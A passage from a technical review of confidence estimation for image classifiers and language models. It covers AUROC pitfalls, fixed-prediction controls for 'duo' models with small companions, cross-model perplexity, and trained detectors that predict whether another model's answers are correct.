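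The correction works imperfectly on real people. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) analysed confidence ratings from 6,912 participants in a public database. Efficiency should be unrelated to ability, but the ratio fell slightly as $d'$ rose, by about 0.08 per unit. A version that subtracts $d'$ instead of dividing by it fell by 0.17 per unit. Simulations produced similar patterns when the confidence ratings contained additional random noise, which the ideal observer doesn't have. Taking the logarithm of the ratio removed the trend in the main analysis, but a weak trend remained when Guggenmos pooled participants across studies.

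*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applies these ideas to four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of the words or word fragments in an answer as the evidence. But meta-$d'$ is awkward for an image classifier with a thousand classes, because the standard version assumes two possible answers and normally distributed evidence.

Evaluating a companion model doesn't require this correction, because it is easy to keep all the classifier's answers and replace only the confidence scores. Psychologists can't ask one person to rate confidence in another person's answers using the same mental evidence.

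### Can AUROCs of different classifiers be compared?

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that AUROCs for detecting mistakes can't be compared directly between classifiers. Detecting mistakes is itself a classification problem, with correct answers in one class and wrong answers in the other, and the problem differs for each classifier because each makes different mistakes. If one classifier has an AUROC of 0.86 and another has 0.88, the second may have better confidence scores, or its mistakes may just be easier to detect. The same objection applies to the area under the precision-recall curve.

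They contrast correctness prediction with detecting photographs that don't belong to any of the classifier's classes. In that task, the labels depend on the photographs rather than the classifier's answers, so every classifier faces the same problem and comparing AUROCs is fair.

The objection applies to an ordinary comparison between a duo and its large model. The duo and the large model give the same answer on most photographs, but when the companion changes the duo's answer, the correctness label can change too.

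Galil and colleagues, by contrast, prefer AUROC for comparing classifiers of different accuracy because measures such as AURC depend heavily on accuracy.

AUROC fairly describes how well each classifier's confidence scores separate its correct answers from its mistakes, which may be useful to someone choosing between two finished systems. But a difference in AUROC doesn't show what caused it. Testing whether a companion improves the confidence scores requires keeping the answers the same.

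### Keeping the answers fixed

The fixed-prediction control uses the "UQ Only" version of the duo. It calculates AUROC twice on the large model's answers, once with the large model's own confidence scores and once with the duo's probabilities for the same answers. Accuracy stays the same, and so does the number of pairs of correct and wrong answers. AUROC can rise only if the new scores put more of those pairs in the right order.

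In the earlier bootstrap example, only one score changes: that of a wrong answer, which falls from 0.85 to 0.58. AUROC rises from 0.714 to 0.857 while accuracy stays at 70%, so the gain can only come from better ranking.

The control can also reveal an improvement that the ordinary comparison misses. Suppose the companion makes the same change and also corrects the mistake at 0.50, giving the new answer a confidence of 0.52. Accuracy rises to 80%, but AUROC falls from the original 0.714 to 0.688 for the full duo, because the newly corrected photograph ranks below both remaining mistakes. That result alone would suggest that the companion had made the confidence scores worse. In the control, the old answer to that photograph is still wrong and gets a probability of at most 0.48, so it stays at the bottom of the ranking and AUROC is 0.857.

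Zhou and colleagues report the control for three measures:

| Measure | Result with the large model's answers fixed |
|---|---|
| AUROC | Higher than the large model alone, by about as much as for the full duo |
| AURC | Lower (better) than the large model alone at small computation ratios |
| Coverage at 98% accuracy | Almost always matches the full duo |

The AUROC result is the most direct evidence that a companion improves the confidence scores. The claim about AURC covers only duos with small companions. A larger companion corrects more answers, which in itself lowers AURC, so the control's AURC should exceed the full duo's by a wider margin as the companion grows.

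The coverage result, perhaps the most useful in practice, suggests that almost all of the benefit at a strict accuracy requirement comes from better ranking. This makes sense because a small companion mostly changes answers the large model was already unsure about. Those answers would usually fall below a strict threshold anyway, so correcting them hardly affects the answers the system accepts.

Zhou and colleagues call the AUROC gains significant but give no confidence intervals or statistical tests, and it is hard to tell from the plots how much of the full duo's gain remains in each pairing. But the direction is consistent across their test sets, and extra accuracy cannot produce any gain in the control.

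### A correction can become a detected mistake

The control prevents changed answers from affecting the labels, but it still uses the companion's information about the right class. If the large model classifies a husky as a wolf and the companion classifies it correctly, the full duo may output "husky" and gain a correct answer. The control keeps "wolf" but gives it a low score, so the mistake is detected instead of corrected.

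A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the large model classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the full duo would change 20 answers, correcting 15 mistakes and making 5 correct answers wrong. In the control, the large model's original answers to those 20 photographs drop towards the bottom of the ranking. If the 15 mistakes move from below 90% of the correct answers, on average, to below nearly all of them, this adds 15/100 × 0.1, or 0.015, to AUROC. If the 5 correct answers move from above half of the mistakes to above only a tenth, this subtracts 5/900 × 0.4, or about 0.002. The net gain is about 0.013, even if the other 980 photographs keep the same order.

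A gain of that size still improves the confidence scores, because the system detects more of its mistakes. But if most of the gain came from photographs where the duo would change the answer, the operator might do better to accept the new answers. If it came from the other photographs, the companion would be adding information that affects only the confidence scores. To distinguish these cases, a study has to report results for changed and unchanged answers separately, as Akturk and colleagues do for language models.

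### Would a better single network do as well?

The control shows that the companion improves the large model's confidence scores, but it does not show that a companion is the best use of the extra computation. A team could instead choose a slightly larger network or train the same network better.

An earlier study gives some reason to take this alternative seriously. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether ensembles provide anything that a single larger network can't. Geoff Pleiss co-wrote both this paper and the Duos paper.

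The usual argument for ensembles is that their members disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and that this disagreement is a warning which no single network can give. Abe and colleagues tested the argument by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble's uncertainty} = \text{disagreement between members} + \text{members' average uncertainty}$$

They measure the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities, and disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose two networks give "wolf" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with the rest going to "husky". Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The ensemble's probability for "wolf" is 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.42, so disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.08.

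If disagreement among an ensemble's members gave a warning that their average uncertainty did not, it should be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones with the same average uncertainty. The test covered ten kinds of five-member ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images overall, but at the same level of average uncertainty the difference was at most a few percentage points and often not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images mainly because each was less certain.

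The team then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. The two had nearly the same Brier scores (lower is better), about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Both improved over a single ResNet-18, largely on the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as between two similar ensembles. Comparing an ensemble of VGG-11 networks with the same WideResNet gave a similar result.

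Finally, they tested whether ensembles perform better on unfamiliar images than their performance on familiar images would predict. They established the usual relationship between the two using 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Ensembles followed the same pattern as single networks in accuracy, NLL, Brier score and a measure of calibration. This was true even of ensembles that mixed four architectures, the closest thing in the study to a duo.

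These results weaken any claim that a second network provides a kind of uncertainty information that a single network can't, but they don't show that a larger network would match a duo with the same amount of computation. Abe and colleagues chose networks with similar performance but didn't match their computation, and they note that a single network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy to train. Their mixed ensembles combined networks of similar accuracy, while a duo's companion is usually much weaker. They also didn't measure AUROC for correctness prediction, so a larger network could match an ensemble's Brier score and still have a lower AUROC.

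Ensembles had an advantage at high budgets in the 2023 study of early-exit cascades, which is some evidence against treating them as interchangeable with larger single networks. Galil and colleagues also found that the larger networks in some families had lower AUROC, which suggests that increasing size alone is an unreliable way to improve it.

But Galil and colleagues also found that knowledge distillation can improve a single network without adding any computation when the network is used. In distillation, a student network learns from the probabilities of another network, the teacher, as well as from the usual labels. This almost always raised AUROC, and typically raised it more than any other training method they compared, including pre-training on a larger dataset. It often worked even when the teacher had a worse AUROC than the student. A distilled large model would therefore be a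 hard baseline for a duo to beat. A distilled network could also be given a companion.

The choice of large model matters for the same reason. Galil and colleagues found that the EfficientNet-V2 family, which includes one of the four large models in the Duos experiments, had relatively poor confidence scores, while some vision transformers had very good ones. A companion has more room to improve poor scores. If a team can choose a network with better confidence scores, a gain over a weak baseline may not be worth the extra computation.

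The closest thing to an equal-cost test of a helper network is the comparison between ConfidNet with its own encoder and a two-network ensemble. Corbière's thesis gives the AUROC values:

| Data and classifier | One network, softmax | Two-network ensemble, softmax | One network with ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 0.9722 | 0.9725 | 0.9790 |
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 0.9854 | 0.9870 | 0.9875 |
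| House numbers | 0.9292 | 0.9298 | 0.9317 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9145 | 0.9226 | 0.9239 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8576 | 0.8638 | 0.8700 |

ConfidNet had the highest AUROC each time, but on CIFAR-10 it led the ensemble by only 0.0013, less than the usual variation between training runs. ConfidNet keeps the single network's answers, so the AUROCs in the first and last columns are computed on the same mistakes. An ensemble normally gives its own answers, which are usually more accurate, so its AUROC is computed on a different set of mistakes. It could therefore be the better system even with a lower AUROC.

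The same difficulty would arise in a test of a duo against a slightly larger network, because the larger network gives its own answers. Coverage at a required accuracy, AURC or AUGRC would be more suitable there, since the test is meant to show which complete system performs better for the same amount of compute. ConvNeXt-Base and its small companion together use about 16.6 billion operations per image. If no single network uses that many, a researcher could test a smaller and a larger network from the same family and interpolate between their results.

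### A checklist for comparing confidence scores

1. Report accuracy beside every AUROC, along with the number of mistakes. If accuracy has changed, a difference in AUROC may not come from better confidence scores.

2. Keep the large model's answers fixed and compare the old and new scores on the same correctness labels. Report the full duo separately, since most users will want its corrected answers too.

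3. Apply temperature scaling to the large model before the comparison, using the same held-out examples that set the duo's weights. This can change which method looks best. Ashukha and colleagues tried averaging predictions over altered copies of each image, and found that it worsened an ImageNet ensemble's NLL before temperature scaling but improved it afterwards. If there are no held-out examples, they recommend splitting the test set in half, fitting on each half and scoring on the other, and averaging over five random splits.

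4. Compare systems that use the same computation. For a duo, the alternatives should include a slightly larger single network and, if possible, a large model trained by distillation. Test them as complete systems, because their answers will differ.

5. Give a paired interval for the difference between the two scores, recalculating both on each resampled set of photographs. Repeat the fine-tuning as well if the claim is about the method and not just one pair of trained networks.

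## Does the method carry over to language models?

The method carries over to multiple-choice questions, at least for the quality of the probabilities. A companion lowers a large language model's NLL further than temperature scaling does, although the scaling provides most of the improvement. The study that tested this did not report AUROC. The AUROC results come from related methods, which take the confidence score from a second model or train a detector on language models' right and wrong answers. Some of the gains are large, but in many of these tests the second model was stronger than the model being evaluated.

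### A duo for multiple-choice questions

A language model gives a logit to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To turn it into a classifier, Akturk and colleagues show it a question with lettered options and keep only the logits of those letters at the point where the answer should come. The options become the classes, and the rest of the method works as it does for photographs.

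The main pair is Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B, open models with about 7 billion and 1.5 billion weights and a computation ratio of about 0.22. The six question sets cover school science (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and SciQ), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and reading comprehension (RACE). The researchers trained each model five times with different random seeds.

On ARC-Challenge, the hardest of the science sets, temperature scaling cut the large model's NLL from 2.075 to 0.496, and the duo lowered it to 0.469. The paper highlights the reduction of almost 78% from 2.075 to 0.469, but temperature scaling alone achieves 76%. Compared with the scaled model, the companion lowers NLL by about 5% on ARC-Challenge and by between 2% (RACE) and 15% (OpenBookQA) on the other sets.

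Akturk and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other pairs. The table gives the NLL on each question set (lower is better):

| Large model and companion | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | RACE | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, temperature scaling only | 0.496 | 0.213 | 0.525 | 0.357 | 0.268 | 0.183 |
| with Qwen2-0.5B | 0.487 | 0.201 | 0.502 | 0.341 | 0.265 | 0.175 |
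| with Qwen2-1.5B | 0.469 | 0.188 | 0.473 | 0.302 | 0.262 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temperature scaling only | 0.721 | 0.330 | 0.650 | 0.466 | 0.339 | 0.204 |
| with Llama-3.2-1B | 0.701 | 0.309 | 0.608 | 0.437 | 0.333 | 0.185 |
| with Qwen2-1.5B | 0.633 | 0.264 | 0.576 | 0.385 | 0.314 | 0.179 |

The duo has a lower NLL than the scaled large model in all 24 comparisons. Some of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs (about 0.005 on RACE, for example), but the duo would not be ahead every time by chance. The smallest companion, Qwen2-0.5B, gives 30–50% of the gain that Qwen2-1.5B gives.

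Even a very weak companion helps a little. Llama-3.2-1B got only 52% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, against 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, and still lowered the NLL from 0.721 to 0.701. The largest gains, 7–20%, came from pairing Llama-3.1-8B with a Qwen companion. The difference in model family might explain this, but the Qwen companion is also bigger and more accurate than the Llama companion, and the experiment doesn't isolate either factor.

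The duo also improved ECE in 22 of the 24 comparisons, but ECE barely changed with photographs. On SciQ, for example, adding Qwen2-1.5B lowered Qwen2-7B's ECE from 3.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points in any pairing.

The two weights need to be separate. When Akturk and colleagues fitted a single weight shared by both models in the same way, it did worse than temperature scaling alone on three of the six sets. Fitting two weights requires few labelled questions. When they were fitted on only a random fifth of the held-out data, the NLL stayed within 0.011 of its usual value on five of the sets. It was less stable on ARC-Challenge, where a fifth is only about 60 questions.

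### Large models that are already well calibrated

Rescaling may account for most of the gain, so Akturk and colleagues tested whether a companion still helps models that need no rescaling. They used models trained with IB-EDL, a method that builds an estimate of uncertainty into the model. Temperature scaling changed the NLL of these models by at most 0.014, while adding a companion trained in the same way lowered it by up to 0.064, so the improvement came from something other than correcting overconfidence.

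BLoB is a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over some of the weights and averages ten sampled predictions. It takes about eight times as much compute to run as the duo. Its NLL was lower than the duo's on five of the six sets, but much higher on ARC-Challenge (1.347 against 0.469). Pairing a BLoB large model with a BLoB companion lowered the NLL on ARC-Challenge to 0.443. On RACE and SciQ, the fit gave the companion a weight of almost zero, as it is designed to do when a companion is useless, so the large model's predictions barely changed.

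### Changed and unchanged answers

Akturk and colleagues tested whether the duo lowers NLL mainly by correcting answers. They split the test questions by whether the duo changed the large model's answer, and compared the duo with the temperature-scaled large model on each part.

The duo changed only 0.5–2.1% of answers. On CommonsenseQA, where it changed the most, it corrected 1.2% of all answers and made 0.8% wrong. Questions with unchanged answers accounted for 89–104% of the total NLL gain, depending on the set. The figure exceeds 100% on RACE because the changed answers made the NLL slightly worse. So the companion helps mostly by adjusting probabilities without changing the answer, which agrees with the fixed-prediction control for photographs.

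### Why a lower NLL may not mean a higher AUROC

The paper reports NLL, ECE and accuracy but never AUROC, even in its appendices. The NLL results make a better ranking likely but don't prove it, because NLL can improve while every confidence score stays the same.

A companion can lower the NLL without making a mistake easier to detect. Suppose the large model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the right answer is B. A companion that favours B over C might change these to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The NLL for this question falls from 1.61 to 1.05, but the model still answers A with a confidence of 0.60, so the mistake's position in the confidence ranking doesn't change.

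Better calibration could also explain part of the gain, since ECE improved. The second set of logits may correct some miscalibration that a single multiplier can't.

The AUROC would be easy to calculate because the code is public and saves each model's logits, but rounding could distort the result. In one training run on CommonsenseQA, the large model's logit for the right answer exceeded its highest wrong logit by a median of 22.1. At that median, the 32-bit rounding described earlier would give more than half of all answers a confidence of exactly 1, tying them with the most confident mistakes. The duo reduces the median gap to 3.8, which would break many of those ties and raise AUROC even if the companion contributed nothing. Comparing the duo with the temperature-scaled model in 64-bit arithmetic would avoid this problem.

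### Borrowing Llama 2's confidence for GPT-4's answers

AUROC results for using a second language model to estimate confidence go back to 2023. At the time, the providers of GPT-4 and Claude did not reveal their models' probabilities, so users could only ask the model to state its confidence. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) proposed using confidence scores from another model whose probabilities are available. They kept GPT-4's answers and scored them with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights. Llama 2 was less accurate, averaging 59% against GPT-4's 73.5%.

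The borrowed score is Llama 2's probability for its own answer, even when GPT-4 gives a different one. If Llama 2 chooses B with probability 0.9 and GPT-4 chooses C, then C gets a score of 0.9. The score therefore doesn't reflect disagreement between the models, and it can work only if GPT-4 tends to be wrong on questions where Llama 2 is unsure. A duo with fixed answers would instead use the companion's logit for C, which would be low here.

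Shrivastava and colleagues tested the idea on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, with up to 250 questions from each. They also tried a mixture, which is a weighted average of the stated confidence and the borrowed one. The average AUROC values were:

| Model giving the answers | Its own stated confidence | Llama 2's confidence | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
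| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |

For GPT-3.5, the borrowed score was much better than the model's own stated confidence, which was almost worthless. For GPT-4, it raised average AUROC by only 0.011. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with so few questions per set, the standard error of each average is probably between 0.01 and 0.02, so this gain could easily be due to chance. The effect also varied widely by subject. The borrowed score raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.522 to 0.648 on conceptual physics but lowered it from 0.720 to 0.617 on business ethics.

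The mixture is more convincing, mostly because it breaks ties among GPT-4's stated confidences. GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of all questions and used only eight different values across the 12 sets, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. Adding even a small share of Llama 2's probabilities orders the tied answers, and any order better than random raises AUROC.

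Shrivastava and colleagues tried mixing weights from 0 to 1 and kept the one with the best average across the tasks. For GPT-4's answers, this gave Llama 2 a weight of 0.4. They describe no separate questions for choosing the weight, so the mixture's AUROC of 0.699 is probably a little too high. However, they also report a version with a fixed weight of 0.001, which only breaks ties. That version had an AUROC of 0.692 and achieved 87% of the mixture's gain, so choosing the weight on the test questions can't explain much of the improvement.

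The paper's headline figures, labelled AUC, are values of 1 minus AURC, not AUROC. For GPT-4, they are 73.5% for random scores, 80.5% for stated confidence, 82.1% for the borrowed score and 83.4% for the mixture.

The choice of measure even affects which method scores higher. Asking GPT-4 each question five times and combining its stated confidences gave an AUC of 82.8%, slightly below the mixture's, but a higher AUROC, at 0.719 against 0.699. Adding probabilities from Llama 2, the second model, still improved this method, raising its AUROC to 0.741.

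### Cross-model perplexity

A second model can also read the first model's answer and measure how unexpected it is. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call this cross-model perplexity. If the first model answers question $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, then

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{second}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

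An answer's perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model gives to its tokens. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is 2.8. If all three are 0.9, it is 1.1. Perplexity is low when the second model gives the tokens high probabilities, so the method ranks the answers with the lowest perplexity as most likely to be correct.

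When the answer is a single letter, the perplexity is 1 divided by the second model's probability for that letter. Ranking answers by this perplexity is then close to using a duo that keeps the large model's answers but gives its logits a weight of zero. The method needs no labelled examples because it has no weights to fit. It is also fast because the second model reads the whole answer in one pass instead of generating an answer token by token.

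Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven open models with between 270 million and 8 billion weights, on up to 2,000 questions per set. Their baseline was the entropy of the answering model's own predictions, averaged over the tokens of the answer. They also tried cross-model entropy, which measures how unsure the second model is at each token, regardless of which token the first model chose. The average AUROC values were:

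| Questions | Pairs | Answering model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) | 15 | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics with written working) | 15 | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 14 | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 15 | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |

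The answers are the same in every column, as in the fixed-prediction control. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a higher AUROC than the answering model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. The gap was largest for OLMo-7B, whose own entropy had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers had an AUROC of 0.896.

The gain on GSM8K was small, and on TriviaQA perplexity did worse on average than the baseline. This contradicts the abstract's claim that both cross-model scores outperform the answering model's own uncertainty on all three benchmarks. One likely reason for the TriviaQA result is that a trivia answer can be phrased correctly in several ways, and the second model may give a correct answer a low probability because another phrasing was more probable. This problem doesn't arise when the answer is a single letter.

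These results provide little evidence about small companions, because the second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair and often much larger. In one of the strongest MMLU results, Qwen2.5-7B read the answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which raised AUROC from 0.588 to 0.841. A user who can run the larger model on every question could use its answers instead, since they were right 72% of the time, compared with 42% for the smaller model. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that they did not directly test a weaker second model.

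The same objection applies to another method in the paper, which takes more compute. The second model writes its own answer, and the score is whether the two answers match. In pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points, this did about as well as perplexity on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749) but far better on GSM8K (0.898 against 0.623). It reached 0.985 in one GSM8K pair where the first model was right 37% of the time and the second 90%, so comparing their answers came close to checking the first model's answers against an answer key.

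Gorbett and Jana score each answer with the second model alone, whereas a duo would combine both models' scores. The TriviaQA results suggest that the answering model's own entropy is often too informative to leave out.

### Detectors trained on language models' mistakes

The simplest way to use a second model is to show it an answer and ask whether the answer is right. Gorbett and Jana did this without training the second model, using the probability of "Yes" as the score. The average AUROC on MMLU was only 0.518, but training raises it substantially.

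In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether a model's response is correct. Each training example contains a question, the name of the model that answered it, its full response and the word "yes" or "no" to mark whether the response was right. After training, the probability of "yes" serves as the confidence score. Like ConfidNet, the fine-tuned model detects another model's errors, but it trains on correctness labels and takes only text as input, so it doesn't need the other model's logits or internal features.

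They trained one kind of detector on about 10,000 answers from a single model, and another on the answers of eight models together. The test used about 3,500 MMLU questions that neither detector had seen. These are multiple-choice questions, but the models wrote free-form responses of about 200 tokens on average, which a separate language model graded against the right answer. The AUROC values were:

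| Model giving the answers | Its own probability of "yes" | Detector trained on that model | Detector trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | – | 0.849 |
| Gemma3-27B | – | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Llama3.1-8B | – | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not one of the eight) | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not one of the eight) | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

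The first row is the most relevant to using a small second model, because the detector has about a ninth as many weights as Llama3-70B. When the system abstains often enough to keep its error rate at 5%, the paper reports 30% more coverage with the detector than with Llama3-70B's own score. But that score is a very weak baseline, with an AUROC of 0.584. The same detector improved AUROC by only 0.016 for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model whose own score was already good.

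A general detector trained on answers from eight models worked better than a specific detector trained only on answers from the model being judged, and it worked even for models outside the eight. Part of this advantage may come from the amount of data, since the general detector was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each specific one. Pooling answers also eases the shortage of mistakes that limited ConfidNet, because a general detector can be trained on the mistakes of any model that has answered the same kind of question.

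The detector doesn't seem to depend much on being told which model produced the answers. In a version given only the question, the chosen letter and the model's name, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Xiao and colleagues also found that a model has no advantage in predicting its own correctness. Llama3-70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama3-70B, was right 78.2% of the time.

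When Xiao and colleagues applied their general detector, trained on MMLU, to TriviaQA, it still ranked answers well but was poorly calibrated. Its AUROC was 0.896, as good as that of a detector trained on TriviaQA itself (0.895), but its ECE was 10.5%, compared with 2.3% for the TriviaQA detector. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered the ECE to 3.1% without changing the AUROC.

A trained detector can also be much smaller than a language model. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) used logistic regression and random forests, which need almost no computation. For each new question, the detector's inputs are existing confidence scores and whether the large model correctly answered each of the 20 most similar questions in a labelled collection.

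They tested it on three sizes of GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI. For the largest one, the AUROC values were:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Best score from repeated sampling | Detector using one answer | Detector using 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.747 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.774 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.894 | 0.911 |
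| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.667 | 0.782 |

The sampling scores measure how much 20 extra answers vary in meaning. With these scores as inputs, the detector had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. With one answer per question, its AUROC was between 0 and 0.035 higher than that of GPT-4.1's stated confidence. For each row, the paper reports the better of two classifiers and the best of three sampling scores, which slightly inflates the results for both methods.

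The low-compute version is the fairer comparison with a companion, and its gains are modest. Past performance on similar questions evidently helps less than examining the answer itself more closely. The high-compute version makes GPT-4.1 write 21 times as many answers, while a companion would add a small fraction to the computation.

Trained detectors can perform poorly too. Mbacke and colleagues also ran APRICOT, an earlier detector that learns from numerical representations of the question and answer. Its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. They used its default settings and say that tuning would probably have helped.

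### Free-form answers and long reasoning

Adding logits works for multiple-choice questions because both models score the same short list of options. For free-form answers, one could in principle add the two models' logits at every token, but models from different families often divide text into different tokens, so their logits don't correspond. Even with matching tokens, several wordings can express the same answer, and the probability of one wording isn't the probability that the answer is right. Akturk and colleagues limit their study to multiple-choice questions partly because calibration is hard to define for open-ended text.

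Trained detectors have fewer problems here because they only have to judge a finished text. Xiao and colleagues' detectors worked on written responses to MMLU, short answers to TriviaQA, and database queries that models translated from questions in the Spider test. For queries written by Qwen2.5-7B, a detector trained on that model had an AUROC of 0.838, and the general detector had an AUROC of 0.891.

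Errors are harder to detect in long reasoning. On GSM8K, the models write up to 256 tokens of working, and a wrong calculation may affect only a few of them. The second model may assign high probability to all the others, which weakens the error's effect on perplexity averaged over the whole text. Gorbett and Jana also tried scoring only the final number, but this gave an average AUROC of 0.618 across eight pairs, compared with 0.663 for the full working.

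*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of detectors on long reasoning. It uses 347,496 responses of up to 4,096 tokens from six open reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion weights. The questions cover medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. Averaged over models and question sets, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.603, and the best of more than ten trained detectors reached only 0.672.

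The best detector was a text encoder, a network that processes the response as ordinary text. Detectors that used the reasoning model's internal features did slightly worse, with a best AUROC of 0.659. Complex designs that mapped how the steps of an argument connect did no better than simple ones. Access to the large model's internals therefore gave no advantage over using the text of its response, which is encouraging for methods that rely on a separate model.

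The gap between 0.672 here and more than 0.85 in Xiao and colleagues' study doesn't establish that detectors fail on long reasoning, because the two studies differ in other ways. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained at most 3.2 million weights per detector and tested on different question sets from those used in training. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, which may often have been able to answer the questions correctly itself, and mostly tested it on the kind of questions it had trained on. A large detector with the same training data might do considerably better on the long responses.

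None of these six studies tests the strongest models of late 2026. The newest commercial models they test are the GPT-4.1 family, and the duo experiments used open models from 2024 with at most 8 billion weights. Akturk and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that testing larger models would take far more computation and access to closed systems. A test on current models would also need many more questions, or harder ones, to collect enough mistakes for a precise AUROC.

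## Why can a weaker model spot a stronger model's errors, and when does it fail?

A weaker model can help find a stronger model's mistakes even though it makes more mistakes. Its predictions only have to be uncertain, or favour another answer, more often when the stronger model is wrong than when it is right. This fails when both models confidently make the same mistake. It can also fail on inputs that only the stronger model can classify correctly, or that differ from the data used to fit the weights.

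### What a disagreement reveals

ConvNeXt-Base and its small companion are right on 84.1% and 79.7% of ImageNet photographs, so on 1,000 photographs they make about 159 and 203 mistakes. Suppose that they are both wrong on 110 photographs and give the same wrong answer on 55 of those. (The overlap is invented.)

| | Large model right | Large model wrong | Large model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
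| Companion gives the same answer | 748 | 55 | 93% |
| Companion gives a different answer | 93 | 104 | 47% |

When the two models disagree and one of them is right, the large model is right in 93 of 142 cases, so switching to the companion's answers would lower accuracy. Disagreement still helps identify errors, because the large model is right only 47% of the time when the companion gives a different answer, compared with 84% overall. A score based only on whether the two models agree would have an AUROC of 0.77.

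Now suppose the companion repeats all 159 of the large model's mistakes and adds 44 of its own. Its accuracy is still 79.7%, but the two models disagree only when the large model is right, so the AUROC is 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The companion's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how useful it is.

### Doubt and disagreement

A companion provides two kinds of information. If it is unsure of its own answer, the input is probably hard, and the large model may have struggled too. If it gives the large model's answer a low probability, that particular answer is suspect. Suppose the large model answers A to a question with four options:

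| Companion's probabilities for A, B, C, D | Confidence in its own answer | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.03, 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

The two scores differ only in the last row, where the companion is confident in B rather than A. The borrowed confidence that Shrivastava and colleagues tested would score A as high there as in the first row. Cross-model perplexity would rank the last row's A as the least likely to be correct.

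A weighted sum of logits can capture both disagreement and doubt. Disagreement lowers the probability of A directly. Doubt hardly changes the probability, but still affects the ranking because confident agreement would have raised it.

### When two models' evidence adds up

Bayes' rule shows what the ideal weights would be in a simple case. Suppose two calibrated models use separate evidence, $e_1$ and $e_2$, which is independent once the true class is known. If all classes are equally common, the probabilities multiply:

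$$p(y \mid e_1, e_2) \;\propto\; p(y \mid e_1)\, p(y \mid e_2)$$

If some classes are more common than others, the product must be divided by $p(y)$, because both models' probabilities already include it. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so the duo's weights should both be 1. Statisticians call a weighted product of this kind a logarithmic opinion pool and use it to merge several experts' forecasts.

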